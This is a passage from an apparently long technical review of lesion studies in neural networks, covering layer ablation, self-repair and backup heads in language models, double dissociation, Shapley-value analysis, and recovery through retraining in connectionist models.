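In a residual network with two blocks, information can pass through both blocks, either one or neither, which makes four paths. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. When researchers deleted 10 of the 54 blocks in one network, only one path in 1,024 remained, yet the error rate stayed around 20 percent. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or shuffled their order. They concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined vote changes little when a few are removed.

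The equation also shows why the comparison with voting is only approximate. The second block receives $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ as one input. Since the block is not linear, its output doesn't divide neatly into a vote for each path, and deleting $f_1$ changes what $f_2$ computes. A smooth decline could also occur if every block made a small correction to a shared estimate, an idea known as iterative inference, so deleting layers doesn't distinguish this from voting.

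In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy without further training. Swapping neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, but a swap tests only whether the order of the layers matters.

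The first layer was an exception. After it was deleted or swapped with the second, the models' predictions were spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons for GPT-2's greater robustness. Units were randomly silenced during its training, which probably encouraged redundancy, and each of its layers contains fewer parameters, so deleting one is a smaller lesion.

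Garcia found the same contrast in GPT-2 Medium, using KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, swapping the two layers changed the model's predictions by less than 0.10 on average, but swapping the first two layers changed them by 2.60.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer finishes preparing the tokens for the rest of the model. Without it, later layers get inputs unlike any they received in training, which may explain the damage. But the critical layer can differ between models, both in where it is and in what it does. In SmolLM2-135M it was layer 11, and ablating the first layer did no harm.

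They also propose that models work in four stages: combining tokens into words and names, building features, forming predictions and sharpening them. The lesions support only part of this scheme, by showing that the first and last layers of many models are more sensitive to damage than the middle layers. The evidence for dividing the middle into two stages comes from other methods, such as decoding the model's provisional prediction after each layer.

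Changing which layers run can even improve a model. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests every group of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B, either skipping the group or running it twice. The groups that the model could skip or repeat were mostly those whose layers produced similar activations. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions without retraining. However, this was the best result among hundreds of groups, and some would probably have scored higher by chance. Testing the chosen group on new questions would show how much of the gain is real.

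### Aphasia-like lesions in language models

In January 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues returned to the old aim of reproducing patients' symptoms. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, they tried to imitate two language disorders in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but what they say makes little sense.

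The researchers used two models of the same depth. In OLMoE, each layer contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. OLMo has an ordinary MLP in each layer instead. To choose what to damage, the researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with each disorder. They scored each expert in OLMoE, and each group of MLP units in OLMo, by how strongly its weights were involved in that training. They then lesioned the highest-scoring components in the original models, up to 2 percent of the total. They compared two types of lesion, zero ablation and scrambling by re-initialisation.

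The test was a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical examination scored out of 100. Scores fell as the lesions grew, and targeted lesions did more harm than random ones of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than the Broca lesions, but in OLMo the two soon had similar effects. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that experts separate language functions more clearly than an ordinary MLP does.

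The evidence for two distinct disorders is weak. The overall score measures severity, so its faster fall after Wernicke lesions doesn't show a different kind of impairment. Showing that would require separate results for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. A classifier trained to tell the two disorders apart assigned 80 to 95 percent of outputs to the intended one, but those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models. The examples of lesioned speech are suggestive but few. In one, OLMoE replied only "Yes" after a Broca lesion when asked how it was today.

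The random lesions were also a weak control. Components heavily involved in learning patients' speech may be important for language of any kind, in which case removing them would do more harm than removing random ones. A better control would choose components in the same way after training on healthy speakers' transcripts, and adjust the lesion until it caused the same overall loss as the targeted lesion.

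The type of lesion matters here too. Wang and colleagues report that targeting worked with both types, but the score curves they present come from scrambling. A scrambled component still sends output to the rest of the model, so some of the loss may come from added noise rather than lost function. The clinical cut-off is not much help either, because even a very small loss could take a model below it. A person scoring below 93.8 counts as having aphasia, and the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82.

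### When a selective loss misleads

Neuropsychologists have long relied on the double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse. This is stronger evidence than either patient alone, because a difference in difficulty between the abilities could explain one patient's loss but not both. They usually conclude that separate modules handle the two abilities.

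Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a network without separate modules for concrete and abstract words. The network used feedforward and recurrent connections to read both. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections. Cutting those connections mainly impaired concrete words, while cutting the feedforward ones mainly impaired abstract words. The lesions therefore revealed a real division between two kinds of connection, each used for both sets of words.

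Chance can produce the same pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism and argues that apparent double dissociations are just the tails of a bell curve. As an invented example, suppose a network reads 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, and a random lesion gives every word an independent 50 percent chance of survival. In 1,000 lesioned copies, about eight will keep at least eight more concrete words than abstract ones, and about eight will show the reverse. Reporting one case from each group would suggest a double dissociation, even though every word was equally likely to survive.

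Hinton and Shallice found a similar case. After they cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network still read 75 percent of food words but no more than 34 percent of words in any other category. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when they repeated the lesion in a second network trained from different random starting weights. It was therefore not evidence of a general mechanism for food words.

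Some modellers reply that a fully distributed network, where all units contribute to every task, doesn't produce valid double dissociations. Plaut's network was not uniform in this sense, because it had two kinds of connection. The dispute is partly about what counts as a module. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle, so each case needs to be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence. This practical conclusion holds however the dispute is resolved.

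Even a complete set of lesions on a fully understood machine can mislead. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time while it ran old video games. Some removals stopped only one game, because each transistor performs a simple operation and the games depend on different combinations of them. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but they did not show what any transistor did, and they could wrongly suggest that some transistors were dedicated to a particular game.

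### Lesions in combination

Testing parts one at a time can also miss important ones. For example, a network with two components, A and B, might give the right answer if either of them works (logical OR). The table compares this network with one that needs both components (AND), using 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Components working | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
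| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the OR network, removing either A or B alone doesn't affect performance, but removing both destroys the function. An experimenter who tested only single removals would therefore conclude that both were useless. In the AND network, removing either one destroys the function, so the two losses add up to twice the network's original performance.

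The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a group's winnings, avoids both errors in the total. It averages what a component adds over all the combinations of other components that might be present. For component $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ components,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is performance when only the components in $S$ work. In the OR network, A adds 1 when B is missing and 0 when B is present, so its value is 0.5. B also gets 0.5, and the two values add up to the full performance.

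The AND network also gives 0.5 for each component, so Shapley values alone can't show whether two parts duplicate or depend on each other. The experimenter can find out by taking the value of the pair and subtracting what each component contributes when the other is missing. For OR this gives $1-1-1=-1$, a sign of redundancy. For AND it gives $1-0-0=1$, a sign that the components work only in combination.

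Removing several parts of a network together can do less harm than removing one of them alone. Researchers evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then lesioned every part of it. The intact network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection, yet removing that entire neuron, including this connection and ten others, did no harm.

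The neuron represented the action "do nothing". Another input excited it, and the loop suppressed it. With the loop gone, the neuron's activity built up until the player froze. Cutting the input too let the player move again. In animals, researchers call this the Sprague effect, after a case in cats where a second brain lesion undid the effects of the first. The player recovered without any change to the remaining weights, so even a dramatic recovery may only mean that the experimenter has removed the source of interference.

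Removing only the "do nothing" neuron did not harm the network, which suggested that the neuron was unimportant. The Shapley analysis, however, ranked it first and traced its value to the loop. The analysis also gave the harmful input a large negative value, which the single lesions had not revealed. Shapley values are averages over many damaged versions of the network, some severely damaged, so they don't predict the effect of a single removal from an intact network.

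The number of possible combinations is another limit. Even this network's 51 connections allow more than two quadrillion different lesions, so the researchers estimated the values from 1,000 random orderings, and from only 100 when they studied pairs. A language model has far too many components to test every combination, so researchers have to use other evidence about how components interact to choose which ones to lesion together.

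## Compensation in language models without retraining

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found one such interaction by accident in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, traces how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. When they removed the three heads that supply the name, the model still favoured "Mary" almost as strongly as before, because other heads had taken over. This happened without any retraining or change to the model's weights.

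### The indirect-object circuit

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, meaning a set of cooperating components, of 26 heads that roughly carry out these steps. Some heads respond to the second "John" by recording the position of the first. Others move this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs attention away from John. The three name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name towards the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

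Sentences designed to make this method fail support the account. If the model discards repeated names, repeating Mary as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7 to 23 percent, while adding one about John did not raise it.

The researchers scored the model by its logit margin, Mary's logit minus John's, which averaged 3.56. They then removed all three name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This erased the information about which name to choose but kept whatever the heads supply about sentence structure. The margin fell by only 5 percent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a larger loss for the same three heads, 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, or 11 percent.

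To find out what had made up the difference, Wang and colleagues remeasured every head's direct effect in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before now contributed most. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers." The eight vary in behavior. Four attend and copy much as the name movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to John. The negative name movers also opposed the right answer less, and one began to support it.

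Joint lesions confirm that the backups matter once the name movers are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. It also describes a test that removed the name movers while holding the likely backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not respond. The margin then dropped sharply.

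The MLPs in GPT-2 small show a similar difference between single and joint lesions. Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP except the first and still get good performance, but removing all the later ones made the task impossible. They did not investigate whether the surviving MLPs change their output after a single removal or are sufficient without changing. Their circuit is also incomplete. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits for the worst choices of heads, so components outside the circuit's 26 heads must matter after some lesions.

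### The Hydra effect and dropout

GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which silences randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step. Wang and colleagues proposed that this had prepared the model to work with missing parts.

McGrath and colleagues tested this idea in 2023, although they had set out to study something else. They used a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family that had been trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention layer and MLP in turn. For each ablation they tried replacement outputs from 15 other prompts, because results from a single replacement were noisy. They then compared each layer's contribution to the model's preferred answer before and after the ablation.

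In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers after layer 18 hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They admitted that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the model still performs worse on average.

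In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the loss explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation across prompts. The 92 percent figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how large it was. It would be 100 percent even if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After lesions to earlier layers, much of it came from other attention layers. After the lesion at layer 23, almost all of it came from late MLPs. In the intact model, these MLPs lower the logit of the most likely token, which the researchers call erasure. When the ablated attention layer stopped promoting that token, the MLPs lowered its logit less. Hardly any other component therefore took over the ablated layer's function at layer 23, although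 compensation there was the most regular in the study.

This model compensated without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues say that they have disproved the earlier hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. Testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, with the same lesions in both. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training may occasionally break a component by itself, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

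The figure of 70 percent does not hold for other models. Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the indirect-object task after damage that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Pythia-410M's margin ended slightly above its original value, while Pythia-12B's fell by about 0.38 logits. The Pythia models learned from the same data in the same order, so training data cannot explain the gap.

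### Single heads on ordinary text

The 2022 and 2023 studies each used one narrow kind of sentence, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. In 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda used up to a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Each head matters on only a small share of tokens, so they concentrated on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

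In several model families, removing an attention head from a later layer often lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. This repair was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. Pythia-410M could compensate for almost none of a head's loss on one token and overcompensate for the same head on another, raising the correct token's logit above its original value. Another head had large direct effects that bore no clear relation to the effects of removing it. A mechanism that measured the loss and replaced it should match the loss more closely than this, though a crude one might not.

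Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, so no later head or MLP can compensate when a last-layer head is removed. Only the final normalisation can respond to the removal.

Its effect follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the number by which normalisation divides it, and $L$ the direction that gives the correct token's logit. In the intact model,

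$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot L}{S}$$

Ablating a last-layer head changes its output by $\Delta H$ and the divisor to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r \cdot L}{S} + \frac{\Delta H \cdot L}{S}\right)$$

The first fraction in the brackets is the old logit, and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula used earlier to show that self-repair can be positive when no component responds. In that example, a 2 percent rescaling cut the fall in the logit from 0.5 to 0.21. The effect is this large because the rescaling acts on the whole logit, and the head contributed only a small part of it.

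The layer normalization divisor usually shrinks because a head that supports the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing the head's output shortens the stream vector, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. When Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 91 percent of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although that head had been supporting it.

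Rescaling does not restore lost information. Apart from fixed offsets, it multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it widens the gaps between logits without changing their order. If a lesion gives the wrong token the highest logit, a smaller divisor will increase that token's margin over the others.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat the number as a rough guide. On some tokens, normalisation added more than the head had contributed, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. An average of 30 percent could mean that normalisation replaced 30 percent of the contribution on every token, or that it replaced the whole contribution or more on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest. The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although their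 introduction presents it as a share of the repair.

Normalisation cannot explain the backups in the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, and the backup heads stood out more clearly. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits and did slight harm once they had removed more than about 140 heads.

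Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the MLPs. These neurons normally subtract part of what a head adds to a logit, and they subtract less once the head is removed. The researchers call this anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same change in whole MLPs.

A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. On more than 40 percent of the selected tokens, the most helpful neuron in Llama-7B's last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. Choosing the most helpful neuron separately for each token overstates this result, because some of the MLP's 11,008 neurons will always happen to change in the right direction. The helpful neurons also differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so the model has no small, fixed set of repair neurons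 for the head tested.

### Why a model would have backups

After finding the effect of normalisation, Rushing and Nanda warned that much of what looks like repair may be a by-product of giving a model internal states that no text would produce. They had at first assumed that the repair served a purpose. However, a language model never loses an attention head in normal use, so the ability to replace one seems a waste of parameters.

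To explain the rest, they propose the iterative inference hypothesis, which they describe as speculative. It builds on the idea that each layer makes a small correction to a shared estimate, and adds that several heads in different layers can do the same job. The earliest of these heads does the job and leaves a trace of this in the stream. If an experimenter removes that head, a later one reads the stream without the trace and does the job instead.

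Rushing and Nanda give three pieces of evidence:

- **Feeding a head its own output.** They added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and the reduction grew with the amount they added. This is what a "job done" trace would cause. Other heads contributed more, however, which such a trace would not explain.
- **Backups at work in an intact model.** On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names with no lesion at all. They count as backups only in relation to the indirect-object task.
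- **Moving the stream.** When the researchers gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. This amounts to zeroing every component in between.

The last result is relevant to self-monitoring because it shows that the backups don't require a signal that something is broken. They respond to the earlier stream, which cannot contain a record of the name movers' failure because the intact model produces the same stream on every sentence of this kind, before the name movers run.

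The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't fit every component. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that heads for basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, do not seem to be repaired. Some circuits also depend on steps in a set order, which later layers cannot easily repeat. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the name movers depend on earlier heads that steer their attention away from John. Iterative inference may therefore explain the backups for jobs that many heads can do, but other parts of the model have no replacement.

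### Damaged input in an intact network

Models can also give the right answer when the damage is in the text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026), Pranjal Garg and Jacob Beck trained two small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences, using only undamaged examples. They then replaced some of the numbers and tested whether the models still predicted the correct next number. The larger model, with ten layers, was still right half the time when 40 percent of the numbers were wrong. After further training on damaged sequences, it was right half the time with 90 percent wrong.

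Recovery from damaged text relies on redundancy in the input. In the sequence 2, 4, 0, 8, 0, 12, the undamaged numbers are enough to show that 14 comes next. The model doesn't need spare heads to work this out, because all of its components are intact. After a lesion, the text is complete but the network is missing components, so success with damaged text does not predict success after a lesion.

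Garg and Beck replaced some of the model's activations on a damaged sequence with activations from the undamaged one to find where the damaged numbers affect the answer. In the first layer, replacements at a damaged number had about 20 times as much effect as replacements elsewhere. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at undamaged positions had more effect, and in the late layers almost all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. They saw the same shift in pretrained language models and describe it as a two-phase repair process. But the shift could also occur when the model gives a wrong answer, because any transformer that uses earlier tokens to predict the next one has to move information to the final position.

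Garg and Beck compared the ten-layer model's internal states on the damaged and original sequences, using cosine similarity at the position of the prediction. The similarity stayed near 0.95 through all the layers when the model was right, but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it was wrong. The successful cases look more like robustness than recovery, because the state at that position was never far from normal.

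They also combined the two kinds of damage. While a model without MLPs processed damaged sequences, they made four, six or all eight heads in one layer spread their attention evenly. Accuracy stayed close to its previous level, and they conclude that the ability doesn't depend on particular heads in a layer. Three features of the test weaken this conclusion:

- The altered heads still pass forward an average of the earlier tokens.
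- The result is an average over the layers, so it could hide one that matters. In a ten-layer model, a 30-point loss in a single layer would lower the average by only 3 points.
- Both models had dropout in training, so they had practice at working with missing parts.

Pretrained models carry information about damage to their input text. Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers on the internal states of five such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Even with states from the earliest layers, the classifiers could distinguish damaged prompts from undamaged ones almost perfectly. Another classifier used the state after the first layer to predict which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer. It gave a failed prompt a higher risk score than a successful one 78 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

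The researchers built these classifiers to read the states from outside the models, and did not test whether the models use the same information to recover. Even if the models do use it, the information is about the prompt. A misspelled word changes the first layer's activations because its tokens are different, and a model can respond to that difference without representing the condition of its own components.

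## Recovery through retraining

Retraining a damaged network on part of what it had learned can also restore some of the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported an early case in 1986, using a network that had learned the meanings of written words. They added noise to its weights and retrained it. The network relearned faster than it had learned the first time, and there was some evidence that retraining it on only some of the words also improved its performance on the others.

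The improvement in unrehearsed words is surprising because a word's spelling gives almost no clue to its meaning, so relearning what CAT means provides no information about BED. All the words share the same weights, which explains the improvement more simply than the idea that the network had kept a record of its old state and was returning to it.

Some people with brain damage show the same effect. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describes EE, a postal worker who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a fall. EE practised half of a list of 54 common words that he had misread. His score rose from 44 to 100 percent on the practised half and from 44 to 85 percent on the other half. Both scores were stable before and after the therapy, so natural healing is an unlikely cause. Other patients improve only on the words they practise.

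### Why unrehearsed items come back

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that even a very simple network should tend to recover unrehearsed items. Their network has no hidden units and just multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. It learns two sets of associations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, perfectly. Random noise then shifts the weights, and the network relearns only $A_2$. If the error on $A_1$ also falls, Stone and Jupp call the improvement free-lunch learning.

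A hypothetical network with two weights shows how retraining on one association can partly restore another. Its weights are 1 and 2, and it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0) and 2.2 for the input (0.6, 0.8). Noise changes the weights to 2 and 2.5, which makes both outputs too high by 1. Retraining on only the first association returns the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 2.5, because the second weight receives an input of 0. The output for the second association is now 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6, which is too high by only 0.4.

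Relearning can also make the answer to an unrehearsed input worse. If the noise had changed the weights to 2 and 1.25, the answer to that input would still have been 2.2, because the errors in the two weights would have cancelled. Correcting only the first weight would leave the error in the second uncancelled, and the answer would drop to 1.6.

Relearning $A_2$ helps more often than it harms because the old weights are one of many combinations that give the right answers for $A_2$. Relearning in small steps moves the damaged weights to the nearest such combination, which brings them closer to their old values or, at worst, leaves them equally far away. The network needs no record of the old values, because the correct answers for $A_2$ are enough to guide this movement.

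The size of the effect follows from the same geometry. Suppose the network has $n$ weights, and the noise adds a vector $v$ to them. The error on an input $x$ is then $v \cdot x$. Relearning $n_2$ associations removes the part of $v$ that lies along their inputs, which cover $n_2$ of the $n$ possible directions. For random inputs and random noise, the average result is

$$\frac{\text{fall in squared error on } A_1}{\text{squared error on } A_1 \text{ before relearning}} = \frac{n_2}{n}$$

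In Stone and Jupp's simulations with 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations removed about half of the error on the other 50, as the formula predicts. Relearning some associations is also more likely to improve the rest in larger networks. With two weights, relearning one association improves the other 68 percent of the time. When a network relearns half of its associations, Stone and Jupp's lower bound on the probability that the other half improves is about 90 percent for 100 weights and 99 percent for 1,000.

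Relearning some associations does less to restore the others when a network has spare weights. If a network with 100 weights relearns 90 of 100 associations, it regains on average 90 percent of what it lost on the other ten. A network with 1,000 weights would regain only 9 percent, because the noise in its weights can lie in many directions that relearning the 90 associations doesn't correct. A network with a lot of spare capacity may therefore be harder to restore by partial retraining, even if that capacity protects it in other ways.

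Stone and Jupp also compared relearning old associations with learning new ones of the same kind. New associations produce less recovery on average, because the network's original weights need not satisfy them. Learning new associations can therefore serve as a control for the general benefits of practice. In an earlier experiment with a similar control, people learned the positions of letters on a non-standard keyboard, forgot some, and relearned a portion, which improved their memory for the rest.

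The proof assumes that the network is linear, that it has at least as many weights as associations, and that the noise is equally likely to push the weights in any direction. Cutting connections violates the third assumption because it sets the chosen weights to zero. If the connections stay cut, those weights cannot return to their old values, so any recovery has to come from changes in the surviving weights, which the theorem does not cover.

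### Recovery or generalisation

An unrehearsed item can also improve because it follows the same rule as the retrained items, regardless of earlier learning. Suppose a network has learned to double numbers. After damage, retraining it on 3 and 5 might also correct its answer for 4, but a new network trained on 3 and 5 might get 4 right too. The improvement is therefore not evidence that anything about 4 survived the lesion.

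*Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) argues that previous explanations had not adequately separated generalisation from true recovery of unrehearsed items. True recovery depends on the original learning, whereas generalisation would occur without it. The paper reports recovery without generalisation in networks with hidden units. Across different learning conditions, the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their values after the original learning.

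The paper found that networks without hidden units behaved differently, which seems to conflict with Stone and Jupp's proof. In the proof, the associations are random, so learning one gives no reliable information about another, yet relearning some still restores the rest. Recovery without generalisation therefore does not require hidden units, at least under the proof's assumptions. Stone and Jupp give the extreme example of a person who has forgotten both French and how to unicycle. If the same neurons stored both, relearning to unicycle might improve the person's French.

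To test whether unrehearsed items recover through generalisation or because some trace of them survived the lesion, an experimenter can train a second network on everything except those items. Both networks then receive the same lesion and the same retraining. If the unrehearsed items improve equally in both, generalisation explains the result. Some trace is shown to have survived only if the items improve more in the network originally trained on them.

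### How the site of damage changes relearning

Plaut used Hinton and Shallice's reading network to investigate why the benefits of retraining spread to other words in some patients but not in others. He cut either 30 percent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units or 50 percent of those from the clean-up units to the meaning units. Each lesion left the network reading about 20 percent of its 40 words correctly, so the two were matched in severity. He then split the words into halves with equal numbers of correctly read words, retrained the network on one half, and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped.

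After damage to the clean-up connections, accuracy on the rehearsed words passed 90 percent in fewer than 20 rounds of retraining. Accuracy on the unrehearsed words, which were left out of retraining, rose from 20 to 68 percent. On average, the unrehearsed words improved 61 percent as much as the rehearsed ones.

After damage near the letters, by contrast, the rehearsed words needed more than 40 rounds to pass 90 percent, and the unrehearsed words did not improve and, if anything, became slightly worse. Lesions to the connections between the intermediate and meaning units fell in between, with 24 percent of the improvement carrying over to the unrehearsed words.

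Plaut attributes the difference to the task each set of connections performs. The clean-up connections turn a rough pattern of meaning into an exact one. Words with similar meanings need similar corrections, so retraining on DOG changes the weights in ways that also help CAT. The connections from the letters have to separate words that look alike but mean different things, so the weight changes that help one word are unrelated to those that help another.

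Both lesions left about 20 percent of the words correct, so initial accuracy could not distinguish them. The spread of recovery to unrehearsed words showed that one set of connections handles a structured part of the task and the other an arbitrary part. Plaut suggests that, by the same reasoning, a patient whose improvement spreads widely probably has damage close to the system for meaning.

The improvement after clean-up lesions may still combine recovery with generalisation. Those lesions spared the direct pathway from letters to meanings, which still produced a rough pattern for every word, even the unrehearsed ones. Retraining could have adjusted the surviving clean-up connections to tidy such patterns in general. To test this, an experimenter could keep the direct pathway, give all the clean-up connections new random weights, and retrain on the same half of the words. If the other half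 reached 68 percent again, the word-specific knowledge would lie in the direct pathway, and the old clean-up weights would have contributed little.

### Which items to retrain

The choice of words for retraining also matters. Plaut's original vocabulary was too small to test this, so he created 100 artificial words with random spellings. He based their meanings on a single prototype, making small random changes for the 50 typical words and large ones for the 50 atypical words. He then cut a quarter of the connections from the intermediate to the meaning units, which left 35.6 percent of the words correct on average, and retrained the network on either half of the typical words or half of the atypical ones.

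Retraining on atypical words helped the unrehearsed words more than retraining on typical words did, mainly because the latter significantly worsened performance on the unrehearsed atypical words. Plaut compares the words to scattered points, with typical words near the centre and atypical words farther out. The average of the outlying points lies near the centre, so practice on atypical words also helps typical ones, but the average of the central points is far from the outliers.

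A network's recovery score after a lesion depends on the experimenter's choice of retraining items as well as on the network. Two laboratories could make the same lesion in the same network and measure different amounts of recovery because one retrained it on typical examples and the other on unusual ones.

### How retraining changes the pattern of loss

Retraining can also change the kinds of errors that remain. Plaut (1996), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, used such changes to narrow down explanations of how patients recover. Work on reading aloud shows that the final pattern of errors can be misleading. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with a single pathway from letters to sounds on 2,998 one-syllable English words. Some words, such as BEAM, follow the usual pronunciation rules, while others, such as BOWL, are irregular.

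After the researchers removed 60 percent of the hidden units, the network pronounced fewer than 10 percent of words of any type correctly. They then retrained it on the full vocabulary, giving common words more weight. Within 90 passes it had reached 80 percent accuracy on every type except rare irregular words. Accuracy on those was about 45 percent after 100 passes and 88 percent after 600. When the researchers removed 75 percent of the hidden units, the network relearned only about half of the rare irregular words in 600 passes.

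The lesion produced only a small difference between the types of word, and retraining enlarged it. With fewer units available, common words and shared rules had the most influence on the weights, and rare exceptions had the least. An experimenter who first tested the network after 100 passes of retraining would have found a selective loss of rare irregular words and might have inferred that the lesion had hit a mechanism for exceptions, which the network didn't have. A selective deficit in a retrained network is therefore weaker evidence about its original organisation than the same deficit measured straight after the lesion.

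The researchers then compared damage after learning with damage before it. One group of networks trained for 1,000 passes, lost a share of their hidden units and trained for 800 more. Another group lost the units before any training and then trained for 1,800 passes. Over a wide range of lesion sizes, the two groups ended with almost identical scores on every type of word. Final performance reflected the number of remaining units and the training material, and what the first group had learned before the lesion had no visible effect.

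This comparison can't show whether the old weights made relearning faster. The networks damaged at the start had 1,000 more passes after the lesion, which may have made up for an early disadvantage.

### Sudden and gradual damage

A network that keeps learning while the damage accumulates may lose less at any one time. Similarly, in patients, a stroke can leave a lasting, specific deficit, whereas a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, can affect more of the cortex without impairing the patient, even after surgeons remove the tissue. In *Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain*, Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2010) use a network model to explain this contrast by the pattern of connections, learning from experience and the time course of the damage. In the traditional account, the regions that survive a stroke are already tuned to other functions and have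 little capacity to take on a new one.

Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2012), in *The effect of temporal pattern of injury on disability in learning networks*, tested timing more directly. They removed 80 units from the middle layer of a three-layer network that continued to learn, either all at once or one every ten steps. Disability, measured as the number of output units with the wrong value, peaked at a lower level when the damage was gradual. With gradual damage, the network lost little during the first 20 removals, then suddenly became much worse, and the remaining removals made only a modest difference.

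In another version of the model, learning almost stopped whenever more than 25 output units were wrong. Losing 30 units at once took the network past this limit, and it never recovered. When the researchers removed the same 30 units one at a time, with 30 steps between removals, the network stayed below the limit and recovered. But they had built the limit into the learning rule, so the simulation shows what would follow if damage impaired learning this way, but not whether it does. The network also had only one pattern to learn, so no other memories could compete for the surviving units.

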